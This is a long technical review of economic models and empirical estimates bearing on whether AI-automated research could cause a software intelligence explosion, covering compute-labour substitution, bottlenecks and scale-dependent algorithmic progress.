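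A ceiling on effort is not yet a ceiling on software. Whether discoveries come faster and faster depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. In Whitfill and Wu's equation, software improves at the rate $\theta A^{\phi}F^{\lambda}$. If compute is fixed and the number of AI researchers is proportional to $A$, growth becomes explosive under these conditions, where γ is the weight of compute:

| σ | Condition for an explosion |
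|---|---|
| Below 1 | $\phi > 1$ |
| Equal to 1 | $\phi + (1-\gamma)\lambda > 1$ |
| Above 1 | $\phi + \lambda > 1$ |

When σ is below 1, effort $F$ levels off, and only the term $A^{\phi}$ can keep progress accelerating. That would require discoveries to make later ones so much easier that a fixed team of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible. The condition for σ above 1 is much easier to meet. Davidson's takeoff model used returns of 1.25, which correspond to φ = 0.2 and λ = 1, for a sum of 1.2.

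The case in between depends on the weight of compute. With equal weights, Davidson's figures give 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, so progress slows. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, estimated the weight from spending, since in a competitive market an input's weight should equal its share of costs. They guessed that compute accounts for 59 to 75 per cent of research spending and settled on two-thirds, which leaves labour with one-third. Multiplying the returns to research by one-third lowers their central estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63, below the 1 that an explosion requires.

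The result depends heavily on this weight. If compute had a weight of 0.4 instead of two-thirds, the returns would fall only to 1.13, and an explosion would remain possible. So forecasters who were certain that σ equals 1 could still disagree about whether an explosion is possible.

### Whitfill and Wu's two estimates

Whitfill and Wu made the first attempt to measure σ in AI research itself. Wages at AI companies have risen while computation has become much cheaper. A company that can easily replace people with experiments should respond by buying a great deal more compute for each employee, and a company that can't should respond less. If companies choose the cheapest mix of the two for the research they want to do,

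$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma\,\ln\frac{w}{r} + \sigma\,\ln\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

where $K$ is research compute, $H$ is the number of employees, $w$ is the wage and $r$ is the price of compute. On a graph of the first logarithm against the second, σ is the slope. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company with σ = 0.5 buys 1.4 times as much compute per employee, and one with σ = 2.58 buys six times as much.

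The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI systems did none of the research themselves before 2025. Few of the quantities are public, so they pieced most of them together:

| Quantity | Measure |
|---|---|
| Labour | Headcounts from the company database PitchBook, which include staff who do no research |
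| Training compute | Epoch AI's estimates, added up over all the models a company trained in a year |
| Research compute | One-third of training compute, for every company in every year |
| Wages | DeepMind's accounts to 2023 and OpenAI's for 2016–2018; otherwise job adverts, salary websites and news reports |
| Price of compute | Rental price per FLOP of the chips that each company was probably using |

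The baseline estimate is σ = 2.58, which implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes. Its standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 by a second method based on simulation. The regression has 27 observations, one per company per year, though the stated years add up to only 25. It includes a separate constant level of productivity for each company.

The second version assumes that research on larger models needs larger experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced research compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the scale of its biggest models, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. This adds training compute to the regression as a control. The estimate of σ becomes −0.10, with standard errors of 0.18 and 0.42. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that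 extra researchers achieve nothing without extra frontier-scale experiments. Even with the larger standard errors, the 95 per cent intervals are roughly 1.3 to 3.9 for the first version and −0.9 to 0.7 for the second, so the two results lie on opposite sides of 1.

### Why the same data give opposite answers

Both results occur because companies spend a growing share of their research budgets on compute. Suppose over some period wages double, headcount rises fivefold, the price of compute falls tenfold, and training and research compute both rise a thousandfold. Spending on wages then grows tenfold, and spending on research compute grows 100-fold.

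In the baseline version, compute has become 20 times cheaper relative to labour, and companies have responded by using 200 times as much of it per employee. That gives σ = ln 200 / ln 20, or 1.8. In the frontier version, an experiment near the largest scale needs a thousand times as much compute as before, so even with cheaper compute it costs 100 times as much, or 50 times as much relative to wages. Companies run the same number of experiments with five times as many employees, so experiments per employee have fallen only fivefold, and σ = ln 5 / ln 50, or 0.4. Economists infer that an input is a good substitute if companies spend a larger share of their money on it as it gets cheaper, and that it is hard to replace if they do so as it gets more expensive.

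The number of frontier experiments stays the same in this example because Whitfill and Wu assumed it does. They had one report of the ratio of research to training compute, published by the news site The Information and covering OpenAI in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. They warn that the frontier estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason. If research compute had grown only 100-fold in the example, both versions would give σ = 1.

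The assumption also weakens a test that might have favoured the frontier version. Whitfill and Wu point out that controlling for training compute should not change the estimate if the baseline is correct, yet the estimate changes drastically. But their figure for research compute is training compute divided by three, so training compute appears on both sides of the regression that controls for it. That leaves only headcount to explain, and the estimate near zero means only that headcount hardly varied with relative prices when training compute was held constant.

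The baseline result is also less stable than its standard errors suggest. Whitfill and Wu obtained similar values when they used only DeepMind's data (2.30) or left out 2024 (2.64). Using only data since 2020 gave 1.49, with a standard error large enough to include values below 1. When they calculated compute prices differently, the baseline fell to 0.89. They describe that result as qualitatively similar, although a value below 1 makes the inputs complements rather than substitutes. With equal weights, the ceiling would be about 325, so the difference would be hard to notice for a long time. The frontier estimate stayed close to zero or below it in all these checks.

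Year-by-year records of research compute at each company would settle part of the disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that conflicts with the one-third ratio. It puts experiments at 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs at 10 per cent, a ratio of nine to one. If the assumed ratio is wrong by the same factor every year, the error would not affect either estimate of σ, but an error that changes over time would.

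To tell which version describes research correctly, we would need to know how large an experiment has to be before its result can be trusted at the frontier. We could not learn this from better accounts. The frontier version is right if researchers always need experiments at, say, a thousandth of the frontier scale, because each experiment then needs more compute as models grow, while the baseline is right if an experiment of a fixed size stays informative however large the final model is.

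### The bottleneck objection

Sceptics of a software explosion argue that new ideas need experiments, and experiments take compute. AI researchers might plan the experiments better, but once they had removed all the waste, adding more researchers would not help. Each new idea would also take more experiments than the last, so progress on fixed hardware would slow down.

Epoch AI used an estimate from manufacturing, where the economists Oberfield and Raval had found an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.7 between labour and capital. Epoch AI argued that at this value a software explosion would stop before efficiency had improved tenfold. In a reply published by Forethought, Davidson reconstructs the argument with the CES function. With equal weights, a σ of about 0.7 limits research to roughly six times its present speed. He was told that economists' estimates of ρ, the function's substitution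 parameter, run from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the limit somewhere between 2 and 100 times the present speed.

Davidson considers these figures weak evidence about AI because such estimates are hard to get right in any industry, and applying them here means extrapolating far beyond the data. They also measure what happens when a firm hires more workers, whereas AI systems doing research would also become more intelligent and think faster. This last limitation applies equally to Whitfill and Wu's estimates, which treat all labour as equal in quality.

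Davidson also notes that estimates over longer periods tend to find more substitution. One explanation, suggested by the economist Charles Jones, is that a factory with a sudden surplus of workers can't use them well at first but eventually finds production methods that suit the new mix. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks instead of years. In the limit, they could calculate a neural network's behaviour in their heads without running the experiment. He grants that this isn't practical. It also wouldn't save compute, because AI researchers run on chips themselves and would need far more computation to imitate a network than to run it.

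A more damaging argument is that research needs experiments, and compute only as a means of running them. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Better software then increases both inputs, and because the CES function doubles when both inputs double,

$$F(AK,\,AL) = A\,F(K,\,L)$$

for every value of σ, including zero. The ceiling disappears, and the condition for an explosion is again $\phi + \lambda > 1$.

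The sceptic can answer that only experiments near the frontier count, such as those using 1 per cent of a company's compute. Better algorithms don't increase the number of these experiments a company can run, because they raise the capability of the experiment and of the final model in the same proportion. Whitfill and Wu's second estimate rests on this assumption. Davidson replies that researchers may learn to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments, and that the sceptic's argument implies algorithmic progress should already have slowed. Over the past ten years the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than before, yet progress has not slowed.

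This is good evidence against the view that frontier experiments are strictly indispensable. It is weaker evidence against a σ of, say, 0.5, because the number of researchers grew rapidly over the same period and could have made up for part of the loss. The world's total may also be the wrong measure. A few companies make most of the advances at the frontier, and they now own a larger share of the world's chips, so the number of frontier experiments available to each may not have fallen.

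Davidson next considers the ceilings themselves, asking how much faster algorithms would improve if trillions of superintelligent researchers started work today. They could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early, optimise every part of the software and think of much better ideas. He finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, which would rule out nearly all of the economists' estimates.

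The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* were more cautious. They thought abundant AI labour might make progress 2 to 20 times faster, but stressed how unsure they were. If those figures were ceilings with equal weights, σ would lie between 0.5 and 0.81, well within the range from economics. The actual ceilings are probably somewhat higher, since abundant labour is not unlimited. Still, the estimates show that some of these researchers find a ceiling below 10 times plausible.

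Finally, Davidson objects that a CES function with σ below 1 makes research depend on its weakest input, even though there are several routes to better AI and only one has to succeed. Developers might improve scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), or have AI systems generate training data for their successors. Each route has its own σ, and AI researchers would choose the most favourable. The argument works only if at least one route can improve AI far enough without large experiments, and Davidson doesn't show that any can.

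Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0 and that compute would not hold back an explosion in its early stages. He says the predictions within this range hardly differ until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but the table above suggests that they diverge sooner. With 100 times the labour, research runs at 6 times its original speed if ρ is −0.2 and 10 times if it is 0. With 1,000 times the labour, the figures are about 10 and 32. Overall, he cautiously estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute will grow 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware.

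### Bottlenecks in the feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a production function. In their paper of September 2026, they ask how strongly each generation of AI speeds up the work on the next, and express the answer as a product of three elasticities:

$$\text{returns to research} \times \frac{\%\ \text{research effort}}{\%\ \text{capability}} \times \frac{\%\ \text{capability}}{\%\ \text{algorithmic efficiency}} > 1$$

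If the product exceeds 1, progress accelerates even if human labour and compute stay constant. They put the first term at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been growing about threefold a year. They put the third at 6.5, using Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The product therefore exceeds 1 if an AI system that scores one point higher on the index raises research effort by more than about 15 per cent (1/6.5).

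To see how close AI companies are, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. Surveys found no clear productivity gain from AI when the older model appeared in February 2025, while Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold even though the fourfold figure is probably too high. That figure also measures only the productivity of people, who are one input to research among several. If labour has a weight of one-third, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, a fourfold gain raises research effort about 1.6-fold, or 3 per cent a point.

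These are averages over the whole period, and the gain per point has been rising. Crossing the threshold would not guarantee an explosion, because bottlenecks can weaken the feedback loop afterwards. If compute and labour start with equal weights, a 1 per cent increase in labour initially raises research effort by 0.5 per cent. After labour grows tenfold while compute stays fixed, another 1 per cent increase in labour adds only 0.09 per cent if σ is 0.5, but 0.76 per cent if σ is 2. With the lower value, acceleration could start but soon stop, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

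Experiments are only one of the bottlenecks they describe. Progress could also depend on people if AI systems lack the judgement to choose good research directions. AI systems that do research also need chips to run on, which leaves fewer for experiments if the hardware is fixed. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

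Training data could also be scarce. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Filtering text from the web gives a one-off gain, but AI systems might help to produce the exercises and simulated environments that developers use to train later models. Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ does not include data, so research could still run short of training data even if labour and compute are excellent substitutes.

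### Cheaper AI labour and more capable AI labour

All these calculations treat AI labour as a single quantity, so that enough copies of a weak model equal one strong researcher. Karthik Tadepalli of the Centre for the Governance of AI rejects this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026). He suggests that no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of compute on those tasks.

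As in Davidson's takeoff model, tasks that only people can do limit research effort even if AI labour is unlimited, and σ now measures substitution between tasks. With Tadepalli's baseline of σ = 0.61, automating half the tasks lets research run at most 5.9 times as fast, and automating nine-tenths raises that limit to about 370 times. More capable AI raises the limit but does not add labour, because the same chips have to cover more tasks. An explosion therefore needs both more capable AI and more AI labour, and an excess of one can't make up for a shortage of the other.

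Each kind has its own returns, and both must exceed 1:

$$r_E = \frac{g_{\nu}}{g_R}, \qquad r_C = \frac{g_{\alpha}}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R}$$

Here $g_{\nu}$ is the growth rate of efficiency, $g_{\alpha}$ is the rate at which the share of human-only tasks shrinks, and $g_R$ is the growth rate of research labour. Tadepalli puts efficiency growth at 0.92 a year (a factor of 2.5) and labour growth at 0.86, so $r_E$ is 1.07. To estimate capability, he combines METR's time horizons with the distribution of task lengths and calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. This gives an $r_C$ of 3.45.

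In simulations that allow for uncertainty in the inputs, both returns exceed 1 in 49 per cent of draws. Tadepalli says this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published estimates. Efficiency has the lower return in 80 per cent of draws. Uncertainty about its growth rate accounts for 45 per cent of the variation in the outcome, because the four estimates he combines range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year.

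The capability estimate is uncertain because the 60 per cent figure comes from only 15 tasks, each of which took people more than four hours. If the calculation includes all 27 tasks longer than one hour, each doubling automates about 30 per cent. Lower success on real research than on METR's tasks would also affect the estimate if the gap widens on longer work.

Tadepalli's σ describes how far AI labour replaces human labour, so the fact that it accounts for only 2 per cent of the variation does not show that the dispute about compute bottlenecks is unimportant. The only compute in his model is what runs the AI researchers, and he states that experimental compute "appears nowhere in the model".

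A rough calculation shows how much this omission could matter. Suppose research also needs experiments, with σ = 1 and Ho and Whitfill's weight of two-thirds on compute. Because compute grew faster than staff, past research inputs then grew by 1.15 a year instead of 0.86, and $r_E$ falls to 0.80. If the compute for experiments is now fixed, labour's weight of one-third lowers $r_E$ further, to about 0.27, and $r_C$ falls to about 0.86. Both conditions fail, even though σ = 1 is more favourable to an explosion than the frontier estimate. With a weight of 0.4 on compute, $r_C$ would be well above 1, but $r_E$ would still be only about 0.5.

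### Experiments on researchers' compute

The direct way to measure σ would be to give research teams different amounts of compute and compare what they discover. Ho and Whitfill propose assigning compute budgets to researchers at random. Cunningham and colleagues propose varying labour and compute together, and because this is expensive, they suggest using AI agents in place of people. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues' list of existing evidence on substitution between labour and experimental compute contains only Whitfill and Wu's inconclusive estimates.

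The cheapest suggestion is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would help to establish the weights but would help little in estimating σ. With equal weights, doubling the researchers raises effort 1.33-fold if σ is 0.5 and 1.46-fold if it is 2, and managers can't guess precisely enough to distinguish the two. A tenfold increase in researchers would make the difference clear, since effort would rise 1.8-fold in the first case and 4.3-fold in the second. An experiment would need a similarly large range, so some teams would have to work with a small fraction of their usual compute.

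*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* catalogues 36 innovations used in training the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much compute their developers used to find them. These estimates cover what researchers used when compute was available, so they don't establish whether a larger team could have made the same discoveries with less.

METR (2026) comes closest to an experiment. It studied spending on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. From interviews with contributors, METR estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement costs very roughly \$2,500 in human labour. It then spent more than \$10,000 in total on AI agents working on the same problem. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress more or less stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. People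 became the better investment once the budget passed a threshold of at most \$3,000.

The agents' budget covered both their running costs and their experiments, so the study cannot show whether they were short of compute or short of ideas. Cunningham and colleagues favour the second explanation, in which agents quickly use up the easy improvements. If they are right, giving the same agents more chips would have achieved little, and σ would be less useful for predicting the near future than the quality of the AI researchers.

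## Measuring whether algorithmic gains depend on scale

Even if researchers could find better algorithms without large experiments, those algorithms might be of little use on a small computer. A forecast based on $E = A \times C$ cannot represent this, because the equation implies that better algorithms save the same fraction of compute at every scale.

Researchers call this saving a compute-equivalent gain. Suppose an old method needs $6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP to reach some score and a new method needs $2 \times 10^{20}$. The gain is then 3. If reaching a higher score takes $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP with the old method and $2 \times 10^{24}$ with the new one, the gain is still 3, and a forecaster can use that value of $A$ at any scale. But if the new method reaches the higher score with only $10^{23}$ FLOP, the gain there is 60, and no single value of $A$ describes the improvement.

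Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT treat the algorithmic gain as a function of compute in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. If the new method needs $C/f(C)$ FLOP to match a model trained with the old method on $C$ FLOP, then $f(C)$ is the gain at that scale. The product form is exact only if $f$ is constant.

### Earlier measurements

Grace's 2013 study of six areas of computing, which Cotra used in her report, came before most work on neural networks. The first version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* describes a later experiment that directly tested whether software can substitute for hardware. It used SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true. The experimenters ran 2019 solvers on 1999 hardware, and solvers from the early 2000s on 2019 hardware. Both combinations solved about the same number of problems, so two decades of better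 software were worth about as much as two decades of better hardware. AI Impacts had proposed the same kind of test for AI.

The first version also cites a survey of more than 100 families of algorithms. For problems of moderate size, 30 to 43 per cent of the families had improved faster than hardware, and algorithmic improvements mattered more for larger problems. Computer scientists therefore knew that algorithmic gains could depend on scale before anyone looked for this in language models.

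Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* used about a hundred image classifiers and found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months (95 per cent interval 4 to 25 months). Hernandez and Brown had retrained individual models, whereas Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to published results. The best-known estimate for language models came from a similar statistical method.

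### The 2024 estimate for language models

For *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues collected the scores of about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard tests of text prediction. They started from the scaling law that relates errors to the number of parameters, $N$, and the amount of training data, $D$. They then let both quantities become more effective with time:

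$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{a(Y - Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{b(Y - Y_0)}$$

$Y$ is the year a model appeared, $Y_0$ is a reference year, and $a$ and $b$ are estimated from the data. Training compute is roughly proportional to $N \times D$, so algorithmic efficiency grows at a rate of $a + b$ per year, regardless of the model's size.

The first version of the study estimated that the compute requirement halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. In the published version, the preferred model gives 6.1 months and the combined result from several models gives 7.5. Later work, including *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, often still uses the 8.4-month figure. At the combined rate, algorithms would have become 22,000 times as efficient from 2014 to 2023, while physical compute grew about a millionfold.

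Ho and his co-authors also divided the credit for better performance using Shapley values, a method from game theory that adds the causes in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. Suppose more compute alone would improve a score by 30 points, better algorithms alone by 10, and both together by 60. If compute is added first, it gets 30 points and algorithms get the remaining 30. If algorithms are added first, they get 10 and compute gets 50. The averages are 40 for compute and 20 for algorithms.

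By this method, compute accounted for 60 to 95 per cent of the progress in language models and algorithms for 5 to 40 per cent. The algorithmic share was about 24 per cent between a simple network of 2012 and GPT-3, but only 7 per cent between an early Transformer of 2018 and GPT-3. (The Transformer is the network design behind nearly all current language models.)

A Shapley share does not measure what algorithms could do without more compute. In the example, algorithms get a third of the credit, but on fixed hardware they would supply only 10 of the 60 points. Another 20 points require both better algorithms and more compute, and the method splits these equally between the two. Lifland used the 5 to 40 per cent range as evidence for his software share, although part of that share would disappear if compute stopped growing.

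Ho and colleagues were cautious about the 22,000-fold figure. Their data contained no gain as large as 10,000-fold between actual models, and they warned that recent innovations might bring little benefit at small scales. They also tried models in which the effect of scale changes over time, and these fitted the data almost as well. Developers had introduced better algorithms and bigger computers together, so the historical data alone could not separate their effects.

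### Tracing the gains to particular algorithms

Gundlach and colleagues instead ran ablation experiments, in which they replaced one component of a small modern Transformer with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, they took the gain from other studies. They calculated the effect of the "Chinchilla" rule, which in 2022 corrected how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data.

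| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| New learning-rate schedule | Less than 1.05 |
| SwiGLU activation function | 1.17 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | 1.44 |
| AdamW optimiser instead of simple gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Normalising a layer's inputs instead of its outputs | 1.87 |
| Mixture of experts | About 2 |
| Chinchilla rule instead of the earlier "Kaplan" rule | 1.2 at $10^{20}$ FLOP, 7 at $10^{23}$ |
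| Modern Transformer instead of an LSTM | 7.9 at about $10^{15}$ FLOP, much more at larger scales |

The figures for the Chinchilla rule follow from the paper's formula. The LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time, was the leading design before the Transformer.

The small gains also combine to less than their product. When the researchers reversed four of the later changes together, efficiency fell 1.33-fold rather than the 3.55-fold predicted by multiplying the separate results. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably perform worse than it did in a Model T. Measuring components one at a time, or multiplying the gains claimed in separate papers, can therefore exaggerate progress.

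To see how the gains change with scale, the team trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar sizes. They subtracted the part of the error that no model could avoid and fitted a power law to the rest. The error fell as $C^{-0.093}$ for Transformers and $C^{-0.067}$ for LSTMs. A Transformer can therefore match an LSTM trained on $C$ FLOP with compute proportional to $C^{0.067/0.093}$, or $C^{0.72}$, so

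$$f(C) \propto \frac{C}{C^{0.72}} = C^{0.28}$$

Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the saving. By contrast, a Transformer with the four older components had an exponent of 0.089, so the later improvements barely changed it.

Extending these lines to the largest training runs of 2023 gives a total gain since 2012 of 6,930-fold in an earlier version of the paper and 3,360-fold in the revised one. In both versions, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, the two scale-dependent changes, account for nearly 90% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The rest of the 22,000-fold estimate might come from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or many small innovations the team did not test.

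At a small scale of $10^{15}$ FLOP, the tested changes reduce the compute requirement by a factor of only about 8, or perhaps 16 with mixture of experts. A 16-fold gain over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023 means that the compute requirement halved every 33 months, about a quarter of the speed that Ho and his co-authors reported.

The yearly rate also depends on the old method chosen for comparison. If mixture-of-experts Transformers are trained with more compute each year, their efficiency appears to grow by 63 per cent a year compared with LSTMs, but the same models save only a constant factor of 2 compared with ordinary Transformers, so that growth rate is zero. The faster rate requires no new discoveries after the first year.

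The size of the total is much less certain than the direction of the effect. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments stopped below $10^{17}$ FLOP, but the conclusions extend to $10^{23}$. Raising or lowering the difference between the two exponents by a quarter changes the revised total from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860. The LSTMs may also have needed better tuning. Switching off one standard setting reduced an LSTM's error from 6.5 to 5.9, and experts have spent much longer finding good settings for large Transformers.

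Some of these errors could make scale dependence look too weak. Gundlach and his colleagues treat the gain from mixture of experts as constant, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates a gain of 7 at $10^{22}$ FLOP, and the other estimates 20 at $10^{20}$ FLOP.

### From a saving of 2 to a saving of 20

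Suppose a developer adopts a method that lets a training run of $10^{23}$ FLOP do as well as an old-method run of $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, a saving of a factor of 2. A run of $10^{25}$ FLOP does as well as an old-method run of $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, a saving of a factor of 20. Between these points, the saving grows smoothly on a logarithmic scale. The developer finds no other improvements for four years.

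| Yearly growth in compute | Compute after four years | Saving after four years | Apparent yearly software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold | $10^{25}$ FLOP | 20 | 1.8-fold |
| 1.8-fold | $10^{24}$ FLOP | 6.3 | 1.3-fold |
| None | $10^{23}$ FLOP | 2 | None |

In the first row, effective compute grows 1,000-fold. Hardware contributes a factor of 100 and the growing saving a factor of 10, so software seems to account for a third of the progress on a logarithmic scale. If hardware were then held fixed, software would bring no further gain without a new discovery, but a forecaster who extrapolated the software trend would expect another tenfold gain over the next four years.

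A shortage of compute also reduces effective compute by more than the product form implies. If the developer has only $10^{24}$ FLOP instead of $10^{25}$, the saving falls from 20 to 6.3, so a tenfold drop in compute reduces effective compute by a factor of 32. Other software improvements would have to make up for that whole factor.

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to use them. In suitable units, it amounts to

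$$E = C \times \min(A, C)$$

With $C = 100$, raising $A$ from 40 to 100 raises effective compute from 4,000 to 10,000, but further algorithmic improvement has no effect until compute grows. The product form holds up to that point, after which the model behaves like one with a hardware threshold. Cunningham and colleagues consider the evidence against the standard product model conclusive, but their experiments extrapolate too far to support that conclusion. They also suggest that a long compute shortage might lead developers to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do.

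### Compute-dependent advances and DeepSeek-V3

Josephson and his colleagues at the University of Chicago reached a similar conclusion by classifying innovations. They call an advance compute-independent if it helps small models and continues to help, or helps more, as models grow. A compute-dependent advance does little for small models and may harm them. An example is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a Transformer needs. Its developers tested it in 2019 on small models, where memory was not a major problem. Its value became clear only later.

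The team tested several advances on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three compute-independent advances together gave a gain of about 3.5. Josephson estimated from the literature that compute-dependent advances gave gains of 10 to 50 or more, and that they account for perhaps 99 per cent of the total historical gain. Nearly all the compute-dependent advances he found were the Transformer and designs derived from it.

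This classification does not fit the MIT experiments well. The Transformer's gain was 7.9 at $10^{15}$ FLOP and increased with scale, which meets Josephson's definition of a compute-independent advance, yet he classifies it as compute-dependent. The distinction matters if hardware stops growing, because researchers could have noticed the Transformer's advantage in a small experiment, but not an advance that helps only large models. The MIT results therefore suggest that compute limited how much developers gained from the Transformer more than it limited their ability to discover it.

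Josephson's main example of progress with limited hardware is DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek built while export controls restricted its access to the best chips. Its final training run took 2.79 million hours of chip time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours, 11 times as many, on more powerful chips. DeepSeek saved compute with lower-precision arithmetic, a mixture-of-experts architecture, and a form of attention that needs less memory.

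The example shows that software can make up for a large hardware disadvantage, but the methods that mattered most work best at scale. DeepSeek's run was small only by the standards of the leading companies, and the comparison doesn't show whether the same methods would save as much computing power on a run a thousand times smaller. The comparison is also limited because the two companies used different training data. Josephson concluded that limits on hardware would slow algorithmic progress without stopping it.

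### Current estimates of the yearly rate

Recent estimates of software progress still differ by almost a factor of ten. In the table, a gain of 3 means the compute or cost needed for a given result falls to a third each year.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1–2.2 | Text prediction, extrapolated from experiments |
| Image classifiers | 2.5 | Accuracy on ImageNet |
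| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | About 3 | Text prediction |
| Open models, 2025 | 3.2 | Cost of running a model at a fixed score on science questions, after removing cheaper hardware |
| Epoch AI, December 2025 | 6 | Benchmark scores |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025 | 16 | Catching up with earlier models' benchmark scores |

Epoch AI's December 2025 study, also led by Ho, gave an estimate of 6 by its main method and estimates of 10 and 20 by two others. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found a median of 16 and, after considering other evidence, settled on 20, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. Ho's later best guess of 10, from the newsletter essay behind Epoch AI's definition of software progress, is between that study's main estimate and Scher's.

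Publications from 2026 use different parts of this range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6, while *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly gains of 1.5 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from higher spending and 3 from algorithms to get 11.25, then rounds down to 10. Using the December 2025 estimate of 6 for algorithms would give 22.5. Both calculations assume that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate if spending stopped growing.

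The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Studies of text prediction mostly leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as training models to reason, which strongly affect benchmark results. Catch-up estimates measure how little compute developers need to reproduce a capability that somebody already has, and distillation makes this much easier. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of a larger model's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute.

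The data are also sparse. One common method is to find models that reach the same score with less and less compute, but a single pair can give an absurd estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that gain repeated every month, software would become $5^{12}$, or about 240 million, times as efficient in a year.

Companies also differ in the quality of their software at any given time, and many statistical models don't account for this. If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most compute, the estimated effect of one can include some of the effect of the other. Parker Whitfill calculated that, because of this bias, the true rate of algorithmic progress could be as little as one-ninth of what Ho and his co-authors estimated in 2024.

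*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) allows for such differences and finds that the compute needed for a given capability varied by up to 61-fold between developers. Algorithmic improvements shared across the industry contributed a factor of 7.5, compared with nearly 5,000 from compute at the frontier. On a logarithmic scale, the shared improvements account for about 19 per cent of the combined contribution, within the older range of 5 to 40 per cent.

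That study found the largest effects of technical progress below the frontier, which seems to contradict the finding that better algorithms help large models most. Both findings can be true if smaller developers benefit mainly from distillation and better data, which the MIT experiments did not test. The study's result also means that forecasters cannot simply use a high catch-up rate to predict the next frontier model.

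### Doubts about the exponential trends

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes argues that several estimates agree on around three- or fourfold progress a year mostly by coincidence. He thinks improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, other than the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, have probably improved efficiency less than tenfold in total, or roughly 30 per cent a year. He attributes most of the trend that Ho and his co-authors measured to the growing advantage of Transformers over LSTMs, and he attributes the falling price of running models mainly to distillation.

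Byrnes also suspects that some gains are counted twice. Suppose a developer uses 60 per cent of its chips' theoretical speed, then buys more chips, and utilisation falls to 40 per cent on the larger network. Its engineers then bring it back to 60 per cent. The company might report this as a 1.5-fold software gain, but an outside forecaster who assumes constant utilisation has already counted the same computation as hardware growth. Such work is valuable, but it cannot continue indefinitely because utilisation cannot exceed 100 per cent.

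Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, an open-source project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about \$43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat cost \$73 seven years later, roughly a 600-fold reduction. He suggests that this reduction could combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering optimisations and 8 from better data.

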